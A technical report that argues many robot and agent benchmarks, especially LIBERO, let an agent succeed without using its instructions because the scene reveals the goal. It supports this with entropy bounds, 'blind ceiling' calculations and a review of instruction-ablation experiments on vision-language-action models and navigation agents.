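# Benchmarks whose environment reveals the goal and so cannot test instruction following

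## What a test of instruction following has to measure

In many benchmarks for robots and software agents, the tester gives the agent an instruction, lets it act, and records whether it completed the task. Readers usually take the score as a measure of how well the agent follows instructions. Whether they are right depends on the agent's environment.

A robot is at a table with a bowl and a plate, and in training it has only ever put the bowl on the plate. When its owner says "put the bowl on the plate", it does so, but it might well have done the same if the owner had said nothing. Its success is therefore no evidence of whether the instruction had any effect. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists ten tasks for a simulated table that also holds a stove, a cabinet with drawers, a wine bottle, a rack and some cream cheese. The tasks include putting the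 bowl on the plate, turning on the stove, opening the middle drawer and putting the bowl on top of the cabinet. A robot that had practised all ten but ignored the instruction would have to pick one, and if it picked at random it would be right one time in ten. If a robot keeps doing the task it is told to do at this table, the words are affecting what it does.

### Terms

An agent is any system that perceives a situation and acts in it, such as a robot arm or a language model operating a web browser. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it perceives and any instruction. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the instruction is the principal's statement of what they want done. The scene is everything the agent can perceive at the start of a task apart from the instruction, such as a table layout, a web page, a game level or a folder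 of files. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks scored in a common way, and its success check is the rule or program that decides whether the agent has done a task.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a triple (l, e, G), where l is the instruction, e is the environment (the backdrop, the objects and their starting positions) and G is the success check, which takes the current state of the world and the instruction and returns 1 or 0. The policy's score on the task is the probability that the agent reaches a state s with G(s, l) = 1 within a time limit. The instruction is an input to both the policy and the check. If the policy ignores the instruction but still reaches the right state, it gets the same score.

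Instruction following here means doing one thing rather than another because the principal asked for it. This implies that the agent would have acted differently if the principal had asked for something else. No number of successful runs can establish that unless the request varies while the scene stays the same. The simplest relevant experiment is an instruction ablation, in which the experimenter removes, blanks or scrambles the instruction and measures the change in score. If the score barely changes, an instruction-blind agent (one that receives no instruction or acts as if it had received none) could have earned it.

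### Four ways an environment can reveal the goal

An instruction-blind agent can do well in at least four kinds of environment.

- Each scene has only one task, in training and in testing alike. The robot that has only ever put the bowl on the plate is in this position.
- There is only one sensible thing to do. A web page with a single form and a single "submit" button leaves a visitor few other options.
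- A score or other feedback shows what counts as success. In a game where the points go up with every coin, a player who never read "collect the coins" soon collects coins anyway.
- The success check passes whatever the agent does. If the check is that the stove is off, and the stove has no power, a robot passes whether it spent its time on the dishes or never moved.

A check that always passes makes knowing the goal unnecessary, which has the same effect on the score as revealing the goal.

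Whether the environment reveals the goal depends more on the agent in some of these cases than in others. A stranger who saw the bowl and the plate on the table could not be sure what the owner wanted, since one can also wash a bowl or stack it under the plate. Only a robot with that particular training history can infer the task from the table, so the same benchmark may test instruction following in one robot but not in another. An agent can infer the goal of the web form without any such history, using general good sense, and the more good sense it has, the less it needs the instruction.

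The case of one task per scene matters most for robots because of how they learn. Most robots in this literature learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times while software records the camera images and movements, and a neural network learns to produce the person's movements from similar images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes both camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Training compares its movements with the person's. If the images alone are enough to predict those movements, this comparison does not train the network to use the instruction.

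Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to how people collect the data. An operator typically sets up a scene and repeats one task in it, so in the recordings a cabinet nearly always appears with "open the cabinet" and a bottle with "pick up the bottle". The network can then learn a vision shortcut, which maps the look of the scene straight to an action without using the instruction. VLAs often ignore their instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that one behaved almost the same when they replaced its instruction with nonsense, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that a policy can ignore an instruction that adds no information to the scene.

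Lian and colleagues also give a limit on what such data can contain. Write v for what the robot sees, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left-hand side is the information that the instruction and action share beyond what the scene already gives, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. With one task per scene, the right-hand side is zero bits, so the left-hand side is zero too. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the right-hand side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Lian and colleagues use the inequality to explain that training fails because the recordings contain nothing from which a network could learn to depend on the words. The inequality also applies to testing. In a scene with one task, a robot that follows instructions perfectly and one that ignores them but has learned the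 task both show zero bits of dependence, so no analysis of their successes can tell them apart.

### Working out a goal and following an instruction

It is still useful for an agent to work out a goal from its surroundings, as when a household robot sees a full laundry basket beside an empty washing machine and loads the machine. People value the same ability in colleagues, and an agent without it would need tediously complete instructions. One could also argue that most requests in ordinary use are the ones the scene suggests, so a score on typical scenes fairly estimates how often the agent will please its owner.

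A test of instruction following has to include requests that the scene does not suggest, such as "leave the washing, take the basket upstairs" when the basket is beside an empty washing machine. Suppose that every basket in a benchmark stands beside an empty machine and every instruction is "do the washing". A robot that loads machines flawlessly but cannot be stopped from loading them would get full marks, and so could a robot that would have taken the basket upstairs if asked. Full marks would be good evidence that a robot can recognise the situation and carry out the movements, and they seem a reasonable estimate of its usefulness on typical days, but they would not show whether it follows instructions.

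Research on children has run into the same difficulty. In 1973 the psychologist Eve Clark asked young children to place one object in, on or under another, such as a small toy animal and a crib. According to Gatlin (1976), *Children's Understanding of Relational Terms*, the children appeared to follow two rules based on the object rather than the preposition. If the object was a container, they put the animal in it. If it wasn't, but had a flat surface, they put the animal on it. A child who follows these rules gets "in the crib" right every time without knowing what "in" means, and only makes a mistake when given a request such as "under the crib". *Non-linguistic responses to verbal instructions* (Bernstein, 1984) repeated the test with objects the children had never seen and again found support for Clark's rules, but the children showed more understanding when they only had to point at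 the right arrangement. *On the young child's use of lexis and syntax* (Grieve, Hoogenraad and Murray, 1977) had found that two- and three-year-olds were almost always right when they did not have to handle the objects, apart from some trouble with "under" among the youngest. When they did handle the objects, their responses changed with the nouns the experimenter used for the same objects. So a child who puts the animal in the crib whatever the preposition may know more about the word than the action suggests, and the same caution applies to a robot that ignores a sentence in one test.

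### LIBERO

Much of the evidence about robots comes from one benchmark, LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study lifelong learning, not instruction following. They wanted to know whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can use what it has learned on new tasks without forgetting the old ones. The benchmark has 130 simulated tabletop tasks, each with an English instruction and 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm.

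The designers began each task by filling in sentence templates, drawn from descriptions of everyday human activity, to make an instruction. Then they chose a scene to suit it, so an instruction about a cabinet drawer got a kitchen with a cabinet. Last, they wrote the goal as a list of conditions on the state of the simulation. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the only conditions are that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is in it, and the run ends when both hold. Since the designers picked scenes to match instructions, it is unsurprising that one can often guess the instruction from the scene.

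Liu and colleagues used 90 short tasks out of the 130 as practice material. Researchers normally test on the other 40, which fall into four suites of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each of the first three isolates one kind of knowledge by holding the others as constant as possible. Trinh and colleagues read the task files of all four suites, and the table combines their reading with the designers' description.

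| Suite | What the ten tasks share | What differs between them | What a newcomer would need the words for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The objects, including two identical bowls, and the goal of a bowl on the plate | The starting arrangement | Which of the two bowls to move |
| Object | The goal of one item in the basket | The item, and the scene around it | Which item to move |
| Goal | The objects and their positions | The goal | The whole goal |
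| Long | Little; most goals have two or more conditions | The goal and, with one exception, the scene | Little, because the scene mostly fixes the task |

Spatial and Object each use a single template for their instructions. *PriorVLA* (2026), a paper on adapting VLAs to new tasks, gives the Spatial template as "pick up the OBJ SPATIAL_REL and place it on the TARGET", where SPATIAL_REL is a phrase locating the bowl, and the Object template as "pick up the FOOD and place it in the CONTAINER".

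The last column of the table describes someone seeing the scene for the first time, but the robots being tested have already trained on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out that a LIBERO test keeps the instruction, backdrop, objects and success check from training and changes only the starting positions, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A newcomer to Spatial needs the instruction to know which bowl to move, but a robot trained on 50 demonstrations of each arrangement can learn which bowl to move in each one.

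For this reason, Lian and colleagues group Spatial, Object and Long as suites in which each scene has a single task, and separate them from Goal, in which one scene has several. Xie and Alanwar classify the suites the same way. Trinh and colleagues treat Spatial as one scene because its objects are always the same. This report counts each arrangement of the objects as a different scene, so the disagreement is only about the meaning of "scene". Long does contain an exception, because two of its tasks share the same living room scene. In one, the robot puts alphabet soup and tomato sauce in the basket, and in the other it puts cream cheese and butter there.

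Current practice is to pool the four suites. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy on all 40 tasks, runs each task 50 times, and reports an average success rate of 98.0% over the 2,000 trials. Spatial, Object and Long account for 1,500 of the trials, and only 100 of those 1,500 take place in the shared living room. The other 500 trials, from Goal, are the ones in which the robot cannot find its task by looking at the table.

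Liu and colleagues found a hint that the instructions contributed little. In one experiment on Long, they replaced each instruction with a bare label such as "Task 5". On their measure of how readily a robot picks up each new task, the sentences scored 0.48 and the labels 0.50, which was not a statistically significant difference. They suggested that the sentences had served only to tell the tasks apart, and called for better ways of encoding language. They may be right, but nearly all the tasks in Long can be told apart by their scenes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robots used even the labels.

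## What the task files show before any agent is run

A benchmark's task files list its scenes, instructions and success checks, so anyone who has them can work out, mostly by counting, how high a robot could score without its instructions. The counting matters because it helps estimate H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains once the robot sees the scene v. Lian and colleagues explain why training fails with the inequality I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v), in which this uncertainty limits how much information the robot's action a can carry about the instruction beyond what the scene already reveals.

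### The information bound

Suppose a tester picks a task at random from a benchmark, sets up its scene v and gives the robot its instruction ℓ. The robot then acts, and a stands for everything it does in the run. A bystander who knows the list of tasks but did not hear the instruction tries to guess it.

After looking at the scene, the bystander's uncertainty is the conditional entropy

H(ℓ | v) = −Σ_v p(v) Σ_ℓ p(ℓ | v) log₂ p(ℓ | v).

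Here p(v) is the share of runs that take place in scene v, and p(ℓ | v) is the share of those runs that come with instruction ℓ. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely instructions. Watching the robot may leave the bystander less uncertain. If H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains, the number of bits that the robot's behaviour has revealed about its instruction is

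I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v).

An entropy cannot be negative, so this difference cannot be larger than H(ℓ | v), which gives the inequality.

In LIBERO's Goal suite, the bystander starts with log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of uncertainty about which of the ten instructions the robot was given. An obedient robot reveals all 3.32 bits, because the bystander can infer the instruction from its behaviour, while a robot that always puts the bowl on the plate reveals none. Another robot might understand which object to move but not where to put it, so that it puts the bowl on the plate for every bowl task and the wine bottle on the rack for every bottle task. Four of the ten tasks move the bowl and two move the bottle, so watching this robot leaves an average of 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 bit of uncertainty and reveals 2.32 bits. The robot would score 60%, getting one bowl task, one bottle task and the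 other four tasks right.

When a scene has only one instruction, p(ℓ | v) = 1, so its logarithm is zero and the bound is too.

The size of the bound depends on which images count as v. A network trains on every image in a demonstration, and most of them show the arm already moving toward its target. Even without the instruction, an image of the gripper closing on the wine bottle narrows the ten Goal tasks to two. So even in the Goal suite, the full 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the task remain only at the start of a demonstration, and the network needs the instruction less and less after that.

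Lian and colleagues tried to measure H(ℓ | v) on the Goal suite by testing how well networks predicted the instruction from the image. Over 40,000 samples, a standard network's average error was 8.51 nats per word-piece (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and their own network's was 9.47. They took the higher figure as a sign that their network keeps the proper uncertainty about its task. But the true value can be calculated by counting the tasks in the files. For ten equally frequent instructions, it is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for the whole sentence. A prediction error can exceed the true entropy by any amount, so the reported figures mostly reflect how badly the networks predict text.

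### The policy that remains without the words

Lian and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around. It gives the policy π, meaning the probability of an action given the scene and the instruction, as

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v).

The term p(a | v) is how often the demonstrators take action a in scene v, whatever the instruction. The fraction after it adjusts for the instruction ℓ by dividing the probability of ℓ given both the scene and the action by its probability given the scene alone.

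At the Goal table, let ℓ be "turn on the stove" and let a be turning the knob. One demonstration in ten turns the knob, so p(a | v) = 0.1. Anyone who sees the knob turn knows the instruction, so p(ℓ | a, v) = 1, while the scene alone gives p(ℓ | v) = 0.1. The result is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1, so the instruction has raised the probability of the right action from a tenth to certainty. In a kitchen where every demonstration turns on the stove, p(ℓ | a, v) and p(ℓ | v) both equal 1. They cancel, and what remains is

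π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v).

A network that imitates these demonstrations perfectly could compute its movements from the camera alone.

This restates the information bound. For the knob, the logarithm of the adjusting fraction is log₂(1 / 0.1) = 3.32 bits. Averaged over all runs, this logarithm equals I(ℓ; a | v), which Lian and colleagues train their network to increase.

Bayes' rule applies only to pairs of scene and instruction that occur together. If the kitchen never appears with "open the drawer", then p(ℓ | v) = 0 for that instruction and the formula divides by zero. Demonstrations with one instruction per scene therefore do not determine what the robot will do when given a different instruction in the same scene.

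### The blind ceiling

Bits do not translate directly into scores, so the highest score an instruction-blind agent could reach, the blind ceiling, needs its own derivation. Take a scene with k tasks. Assume that the tester assigns them equally often, that they are mutually exclusive (a run can complete at most one of them), and that the robot has no information about the choice apart from the instruction it ignores. Its behaviour is then the same whichever task the tester has chosen. Let q₁ to q_k be the probabilities that it completes each task. They add up to at most 1, so its expected score is

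(1/k) q₁ + (1/k) q₂ + … + (1/k) q_k ≤ 1/k.

The limit is 1/k whether the robot does the same task every time or picks one at random. Hou and Zhao (2026) state the same limit for a model that ignores language. Their benchmark, *LangGap*, adds new instructions to LIBERO's scenes.

If some tasks come up more often than others, a robot blind to the instruction does best by always doing the most common one, and its ceiling is that task's share of the runs. Two benchmarks can therefore have the same entropy but different ceilings. Six equally likely tasks give log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits and a ceiling of 17%. One task that fills half the runs, with nine others sharing the rest equally, also gives 2.58 bits, but the ceiling is 50%. A benchmark could offer many instructions in a scene and report a respectable entropy, yet still let a robot that ignores the instructions succeed in half the runs.

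For a whole benchmark, the ceiling is the average over scenes, weighted by how many runs each scene gets. When every task gets the same number of runs, a scene with k of the K tasks has weight k/K and ceiling 1/k, so it contributes 1/K. Adding up the contributions gives

blind ceiling = number of distinct scenes / number of tasks.

### LIBERO's four suites

The counts in the table below come from Trinh and colleagues, who checked that their copies of LIBERO's task files matched the public ones byte for byte. The ceilings are this report's own calculation.

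| Suite | Tasks | Distinct scenes | H(ℓ \| v) at the start | Blind ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 1 | 3.32 bits | 10% |
| Long | 10 | 9 | 0.2 bits | 90% |
| Object | 10 | 10 | 0 bits | 100% |
| Spatial | 10 | 10 arrangements | 0 bits | 100% |
| All four | 40 | 30 | 0.88 bits | 75% |

In Long, eight of the ten tasks each have their own scene, so they contribute nothing to the entropy. The other two share a living room, which leaves one bit of uncertainty in a fifth of the runs, or 0.2 bits on average. A robot that never receives the instruction could pass all the runs of the eight tasks and half the runs of the other two, or 90% overall.

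Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, a benchmark in which most scenes have many tasks, arrived at the same total entropy for LIBERO. Their measure, scene entropy, is the uncertainty about the task given the starting scene in the training data. For equal numbers of demonstrations per task it is

H_scene = Σ_s (K_s / K) log₂ K_s,

where K_s is the number of tasks in scene s and K is the total. They get 0.880 bits for the four LIBERO suites and 3.782 bits for their own 75 tasks in six scenes. By the counting rule, the ceiling for those 75 tasks would be 6/75, or 8%, if no run can complete two of them. For LIBERO, the average of 0.88 bits may give a misleading impression. Spread evenly over the runs, that much uncertainty would mean a ceiling of about 54%. The ceiling is 75% because nearly all the uncertainty is in the Goal suite.

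The ceilings in the table are for a robot that has learned the tasks from demonstrations in the same scenes and carries them out without error, with equally many runs per task. A real robot without the instruction would do somewhat worse. The robot must also be able to tell the ten Spatial arrangements apart by sight. If it could not, it would have to choose between two identical bowls, and the ceiling would fall to about 50% on Spatial and 62.5% over the four suites. That seems too pessimistic, since a network that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone passed 90.2% of Spatial runs. It averaged 71.4% over the four suites, close to the calculated 75%.

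The assumption that a run can complete only one task is the most open to challenge. The goal conditions that Trinh and colleagues list do not penalise a robot for doing other things before it meets them. The conditions for the ten Goal tasks also hardly conflict. The bowl can be in only one of its four destinations at a time, and the bottle in only one of two, but a single arrangement could satisfy six of the ten goals: the stove is on, the middle drawer is open, the bottle is on the rack, the cream cheese is in the bowl, the bowl is on the plate and the plate is in front of the stove.

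A blind robot that worked through the tasks one after another would pass whenever it reached the right one before time ran out. If it could complete m tasks per run, its ceiling in the Goal suite would be m/10 instead of 1/10. The time limit restricts m. Trinh and colleagues allowed 300 steps per run in their experiments, and Liu and colleagues allowed 600. The 10% ceiling is still reasonable for robots that learn from demonstrations, since each demonstration ends after one task. It would be less reliable for an agent trained by trial and error to pass as often as possible.

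The two tasks that share a living room in Long have the same weakness, since each requires only that its own two groceries be in the basket. A robot that puts all four in would pass either task, if they fit and it has enough time. That would raise Long's ceiling to 100% and the four-suite ceiling to 77.5%.

Feng and colleagues' policy averages 98.0% over the four suites. Even with perfect scores on Spatial, Object and Long, it would need 92% on Goal to reach that average. A robot that doesn't see the instructions and attempts one task per run gets 10% on Goal. The policy must therefore be using its instructions, at least to tell ten familiar sentences apart. However, a robot that uses no instructions could still earn 75 of those 98 points from the other three suites.

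The high ceilings come from the choice of tasks more than from the scenes. Hou and Zhao looked for other tasks a robot could do in the scenes of Spatial, Object and Goal, such as putting the bowl on the stove instead of on the plate, as in the official task. They found 59, each starting from exactly the same scene as an official task, and checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp each object and reach each destination. With these included, Spatial has 38 tasks in ten arrangements, Object has 32 in ten scenes and Goal has 19 in one. On the same assumptions as before, the ceilings fall to 26%, 31% and 5%. LIBERO's designers were not trying to test instruction following, but they could have made a far more demanding test of it without building any new scenes.

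### Audits of instructions in training data

LIBERO is small enough for its scenes to be counted. Large collections of recordings from real robots are harder to audit because nobody has labelled which images count as the same scene. Lian and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the scenes in such collections reveal the task. Using two of these collections, they trained one network on images alone and another on images and instructions. The error in predicting the demonstrators' movements was 0.13 with images alone and 0.08 with instructions added. They call these errors comparable, though the instruction does seem to help. Much of the movement is predictable without it, but some of that predictability must come from images in which the arm is already moving toward its target.

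*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) is the audit of instructions that researchers cite most often. It examines five collections used to train or test VLAs and compares them with other collections of instructions. Its main finding is that the number of different instructions in the VLA collections is less than 2% of the total number of instructions. ALFRED, in the last row below, is a collection of household tasks designed around language.

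| Collection | Different sentences | As a share of all sentences | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| LIBERO | 112 | 1.72% | 79 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 1.81% | 928 |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 |

Hou and Zhao cite this finding as a data-level explanation for why models learn to ignore language, but the percentages alone cannot support that. All 50 demonstrations of a LIBERO task use the same sentence, so even if each of the 130 tasks had a different sentence, only 130 of the 6,500 sentences, or 2%, would be distinct. Wanna and colleagues similarly attribute the low figures to people recording many trials of each command.

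A dataset can repeat a few commands many times and still leave them unpredictable from the scene. LIBERO's Goal and Long suites each have ten sentences over 500 demonstrations, so both are 2% unique, but the scene leaves 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the command in Goal and only 0.2 in Long. Conversely, if a thousand different rooms each had their own elaborate instruction, the instructions would be 100% unique, but a robot that memorised the rooms would never need to read them. LIBERO and Language Table have almost the same percentage of unique instructions, but Language Table has over a thousand times as many different sentences. Its sentences ask for open-ended rearrangements of objects on a table, such as moving a red circle below a red star. It seems unlikely that a robot could guess such a request from the starting position.

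The denominators are also a problem. Wanna and colleagues count over 864,000 sentences in BRIDGE, a collection of kitchen-type tasks, while Lian and colleagues list 25,460 recordings for what appears to be the same collection. That is about 34 sentences per recording, which suggests that the count repeats the instruction at every time step. If so, dividing by recordings instead raises the share of different sentences in BRIDGE from 1.4% to about 46%. For RT-1, a collection from Google's robots, dividing by Lian and colleagues' figure of 79,499 recordings gives about 0.7%, which is still very low.

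The audit also found that RT-1's whole vocabulary is 49 words and that some of its verbs go with particular objects. The robot often picks up a banana but never moves one next to something else, and it knocks over hardly anything except cans. In such data, knowing which object is involved narrows down the action considerably. Wanna and colleagues suggest that a network trained this way may learn to ignore the command, because neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. If several objects are on the counter, though, the robot still needs the noun to know which one to act on.

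The audit also found that almost no instructions in any of the collections contain "not" or "if". Instructions such as "pick up the apple that is not rotten" or "if the drawer is open, close it" would require a robot to use more than the noun. A robot trained only on short commands can often do well by spotting one or two words. The lack of more complex instructions limits what robots can learn about language, even when the scene does not reveal the task.

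Wanna and colleagues found that robots learn from repetitive, simple language, but they studied only the text and say they did not check how the instructions relate to the images or movements. No one has yet measured how well the scene predicts the instruction in the large real-world collections. A count like the one for LIBERO would require grouping the recordings by scene first.

### Whether a particular robot ignores its instructions

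Lian and colleagues conclude from the bound that one-task scenes prevent a network from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already captures. The mathematics supports a weaker claim. Let L(v) be the one instruction that appears with scene v, and let m(v) be the average action that demonstrators take there. A network f that learns by minimising its squared error does as well as possible if

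f(v, L(v)) = m(v)

in every training scene. The equation places no condition on f(v, ℓ) for any other instruction ℓ. A network that ignores ℓ can satisfy it, and so can a network that would do something different for every instruction. Their training errors are equal, so the demonstrations favour neither. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as the network's design and what it learned from earlier data.

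A robot may even end up relying on the sentence too much. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, point out that in LIBERO the instruction usually identifies the task on its own, and that outside the Goal suite the scene does too. In their notation, with T for the task and s for the scene,

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0.

The demonstrations of each task follow much the same path, so a network can fit them by using the instruction to select a memorized movement and ignoring where the objects are. A robot controlled by such a network depends on its instruction, but it would still fail if someone moved the bowl to the other side of the table, because it has not learned to combine the words with what it sees.

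Robots with the same benchmark scores can use different cues. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports an experiment that keeps a LIBERO scene as it was in training, asks for a different object in it, and records where the gripper first closes. Three VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, went to the location used in the scene's usual task. Physical Intelligence's π₀ and π₀.₅ responded to the instruction, but they went to where the named object had been in training, so they too were relying on memory. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the task files, which were the same for all five models.

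The files may still help predict where a robot will rely on the instruction and where it will rely on the scene. Chen and colleagues ran π₀.₅ through 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions and compared its movements with the tasks it had practised. When it went wrong in the Goal suite, it often carried out another practised task, so the altered words had changed its behaviour. In the Long suite, it usually carried on with the scene's original task. This is what one would expect if training had made the network use words in Goal, where ten tasks share a table, and let it use the scene in Long, where they do not. But this is only one comparison, and the suites differ in other ways, such as task length.

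Words can have some influence even where the scene makes them unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short plan in English before each burst of movement. When they replaced the names of objects in the plan with wrong ones, the success rate fell by 19.3 percentage points in the Goal suite, but also by 6.2 in Spatial, 4.7 in Long and 3.2 in Object. If the model had ignored text in those last three suites, its success rate would not have fallen there. These three drops are small, however, and Trinh and colleagues did not test them statistically. They also come from changes to the model's own plan, which may not affect it in the same way as a user's instruction.

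An instruction can also affect a network's internal computation without determining what the robot does. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes policies whose internal predictions of the next action shift when the instruction changes, while the network's attention can stay on the original object. A robot with such a policy may still fail to follow the new instruction.

A robot's behaviour on LIBERO may also not generalise to other settings. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that language does influence the predicted actions on LIBERO, and suggests that the benchmark's short instructions and constrained layouts may make that influence look weaker than it would be where the scene reveals less about the goal. A robot that hardly reacts to its instruction in a kitchen with one task might react more in a kitchen with ten. The task files cannot show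 whether this is true, so testers have to remove or change the instruction and see what the robot does.

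## Experiments that withhold the instruction from robots and navigation agents

An experimenter can withhold the instruction either by training an agent that never receives instructions or by blanking the instructions when testing an agent that was trained with them. The two experiments test different things, and a low score is much harder to interpret in the second.

### History: navigation and household agents, 2018 to 2020

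The early experiments are mainly of historical interest, because the agents were small networks that failed most of the time. All of these experiments trained agents without instructions.

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) objected that papers on agents that move through simulated buildings often compared a new agent with one that moved at random. An agent can beat a random walker by learning to use doors and corridors, without learning anything about language. Thomason and colleagues therefore retrained published networks with the original code, replacing the images, the instruction or both with zeros.

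In the Room-to-Room benchmark, the agent receives a written route through a home represented by linked photographs. In the THOR-Nav benchmark, it starts at a random spot in a simulated kitchen and must approach the fridge, the garbage can or the microwave, depending on the question it is given.

| Agent | Room-to-Room, new homes | THOR-Nav, familiar kitchens | THOR-Nav, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
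| Images and language | 19.6% | 77.7% | 18.1% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 35.6% | 7.5% |
| Language only | 22.1% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Simple baseline | 16.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% |

The simple baseline picks a random direction and takes up to five steps forward in Room-to-Room, and makes 100 random moves in THOR-Nav. In every column of results, at least one agent with a single kind of input beat this baseline. In Room-to-Room, the agent without images also beat the full network.

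The 35.6% in familiar kitchens is close to the one third that an agent would score by ignoring the question and always going to the fridge, if the three targets came up equally often. The full network reached 77.7%, so it must have been using the question. In Room-to-Room, the written route added only three points, which is weak evidence that the network used language.

The scores also depended on the training method. In the runs above, the agent always moved along the correct route during training, whatever it predicted. When Thomason and colleagues instead let it follow its own predictions, the images-only agent reached 13.3% in new homes, below the simple baseline, while the full network reached 21.8%. The images-only agent did far better in homes from the training set, where it could have memorised something about the building. It reached 30.6% there, and the full network reached 38.6%.

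Thomason and colleagues ran the same test on question answering. In the EQA benchmark, the network sees the last five images on the way to an object and answers a question about it, such as what colour the bathtub is. The network was right 44.2% of the time without the question and 64.0% with it, while a simple baseline that always gave the most common answer was right 19.8% of the time. Without the question, the network could often be right by naming a prominent colour or a likely room. In IQUAD V1, whose designers generated room layouts at random to make guessing harder, the network without the question barely beat the baseline, scoring 43.5% against 41.7%. The full network scored 88.3%.

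They recommended that every new benchmark of this kind report results for agents with each input removed in turn. All three then helped create *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), which did so. It contains 25,743 written instructions for household tasks in 120 simulated rooms, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. An expert demonstration takes 50 actions on average. The agent without language completed 0.0% of validation tasks and 0.2% of test tasks.

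A score of zero on ALFRED without instructions shows very little about what the instructions contributed, because the agent almost always failed even with them. Shridhar and colleagues concluded that the tasks need both vision and language, but their basic network with both inputs completed only 2.4% of validation tasks in familiar rooms and 0.1% in new ones. People completed 91% of a sample of the test tasks.

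In tests on single steps, the software moved the agent along the expert's route up to some step, such as heating a potato, and then let it continue alone. In familiar rooms, the agent without language averaged 59% over eight kinds of step, and the basic network with language averaged 67%. The agent without language was slightly better at heating things (87% against 85%), presumably because the next step is fairly obvious when the agent is holding a potato in front of a microwave. It was much worse at going to the right place (28% against 49%), because the room alone does not show which object comes next.

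A task has about 7.5 such steps. If each succeeded independently 59% of the time, the agent would finish about 2% of tasks, and at 67% it would finish about 5%. The real scores were lower, since an agent acting on its own has to continue from wherever its earlier mistakes leave it. So the agent without language failed partly because it lacked information and partly because it had to get a long series of steps right. The gap between 59% and 67% gives a better idea of how much the instructions helped this network than the gap between 0.0% and 2.4%.

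*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the Room-to-Room routes into continuous 3D buildings, where an agent advances 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time and can get stuck on furniture. In new buildings, the basic network reached the goal in 20% of runs with instructions and 17% without. A random agent and a hand-written one each succeeded in about 3%. The network had therefore mostly learned how to move through a building and where routes tend to lead. Krantz and colleagues attributed the 17% to regularities shared by the routes. Their best agent, with a better design and more elaborate training, reached 32%, but they did not train a version without instructions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from language.

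### Robot arms that train without instructions

Lian and colleagues ran three pilot experiments that withheld the instruction from a recent vision-language-action (VLA) model. They trained the model on camera images alone and compared it with the same network trained normally.

One experiment used 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark in which a humanoid robot does things like putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The robot succeeded in 44.6% of runs without instructions and 47.8% with them. Each condition had 1,200 runs, 50 per task, and a gap of about three points could easily be chance. Lian and colleagues reasonably conclude that a robot can get most of the normal score on this benchmark from vision alone.

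The average hides large differences between tasks. The robot without instructions did better than the normal one on ten of the 24 tasks. It put a bottle in a cabinet and closed it in 70% of runs, compared with 46% for the normal robot, but moved an object from a plate to a bowl in only 26% of runs, compared with 60%. With fifty runs, a gap of 34 points is unlikely to be luck. Perhaps the instruction mattered in some of these scenes, or perhaps two separately trained networks end up good at different tasks. Repeating the training several times would help to separate these explanations.

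The experiment on LIBERO is easier to interpret because the scenes can be counted. The robot without instructions scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the normal robot. On Goal, where ten tasks share one table, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4%. The blind ceilings (the best expected scores without instructions), calculated from the task files, are 100% on Spatial and Object, 90% on Long and 10% on Goal. The close match suggests that the robot had learned the movements well and lacked only the knowledge of which task to do.

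The third experiment used the two networks trained on recordings of real robots from the BridgeData V2 and Fractal collections, one with instructions and one without. The network without instructions had predicted the demonstrators' movements only somewhat worse than the other. Lian and colleagues tested both in SimplerEnv, a simulator with four tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel and stacking a green cube on a yellow one. The network with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of runs, and the one without succeeded in almost none.

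Lian and colleagues regard this as their main evidence for the vision shortcut, since the network fitted its training data fairly well and then failed in a new setting. But the result seems to be evidence against the normal robot relying on a shortcut from images to actions. If it had, it should have failed in the new setting too, but it succeeded more than half the time, so training with instructions made a large difference. The words may have told the robot what to do during the test, or they may have helped the network learn which objects matter during training.

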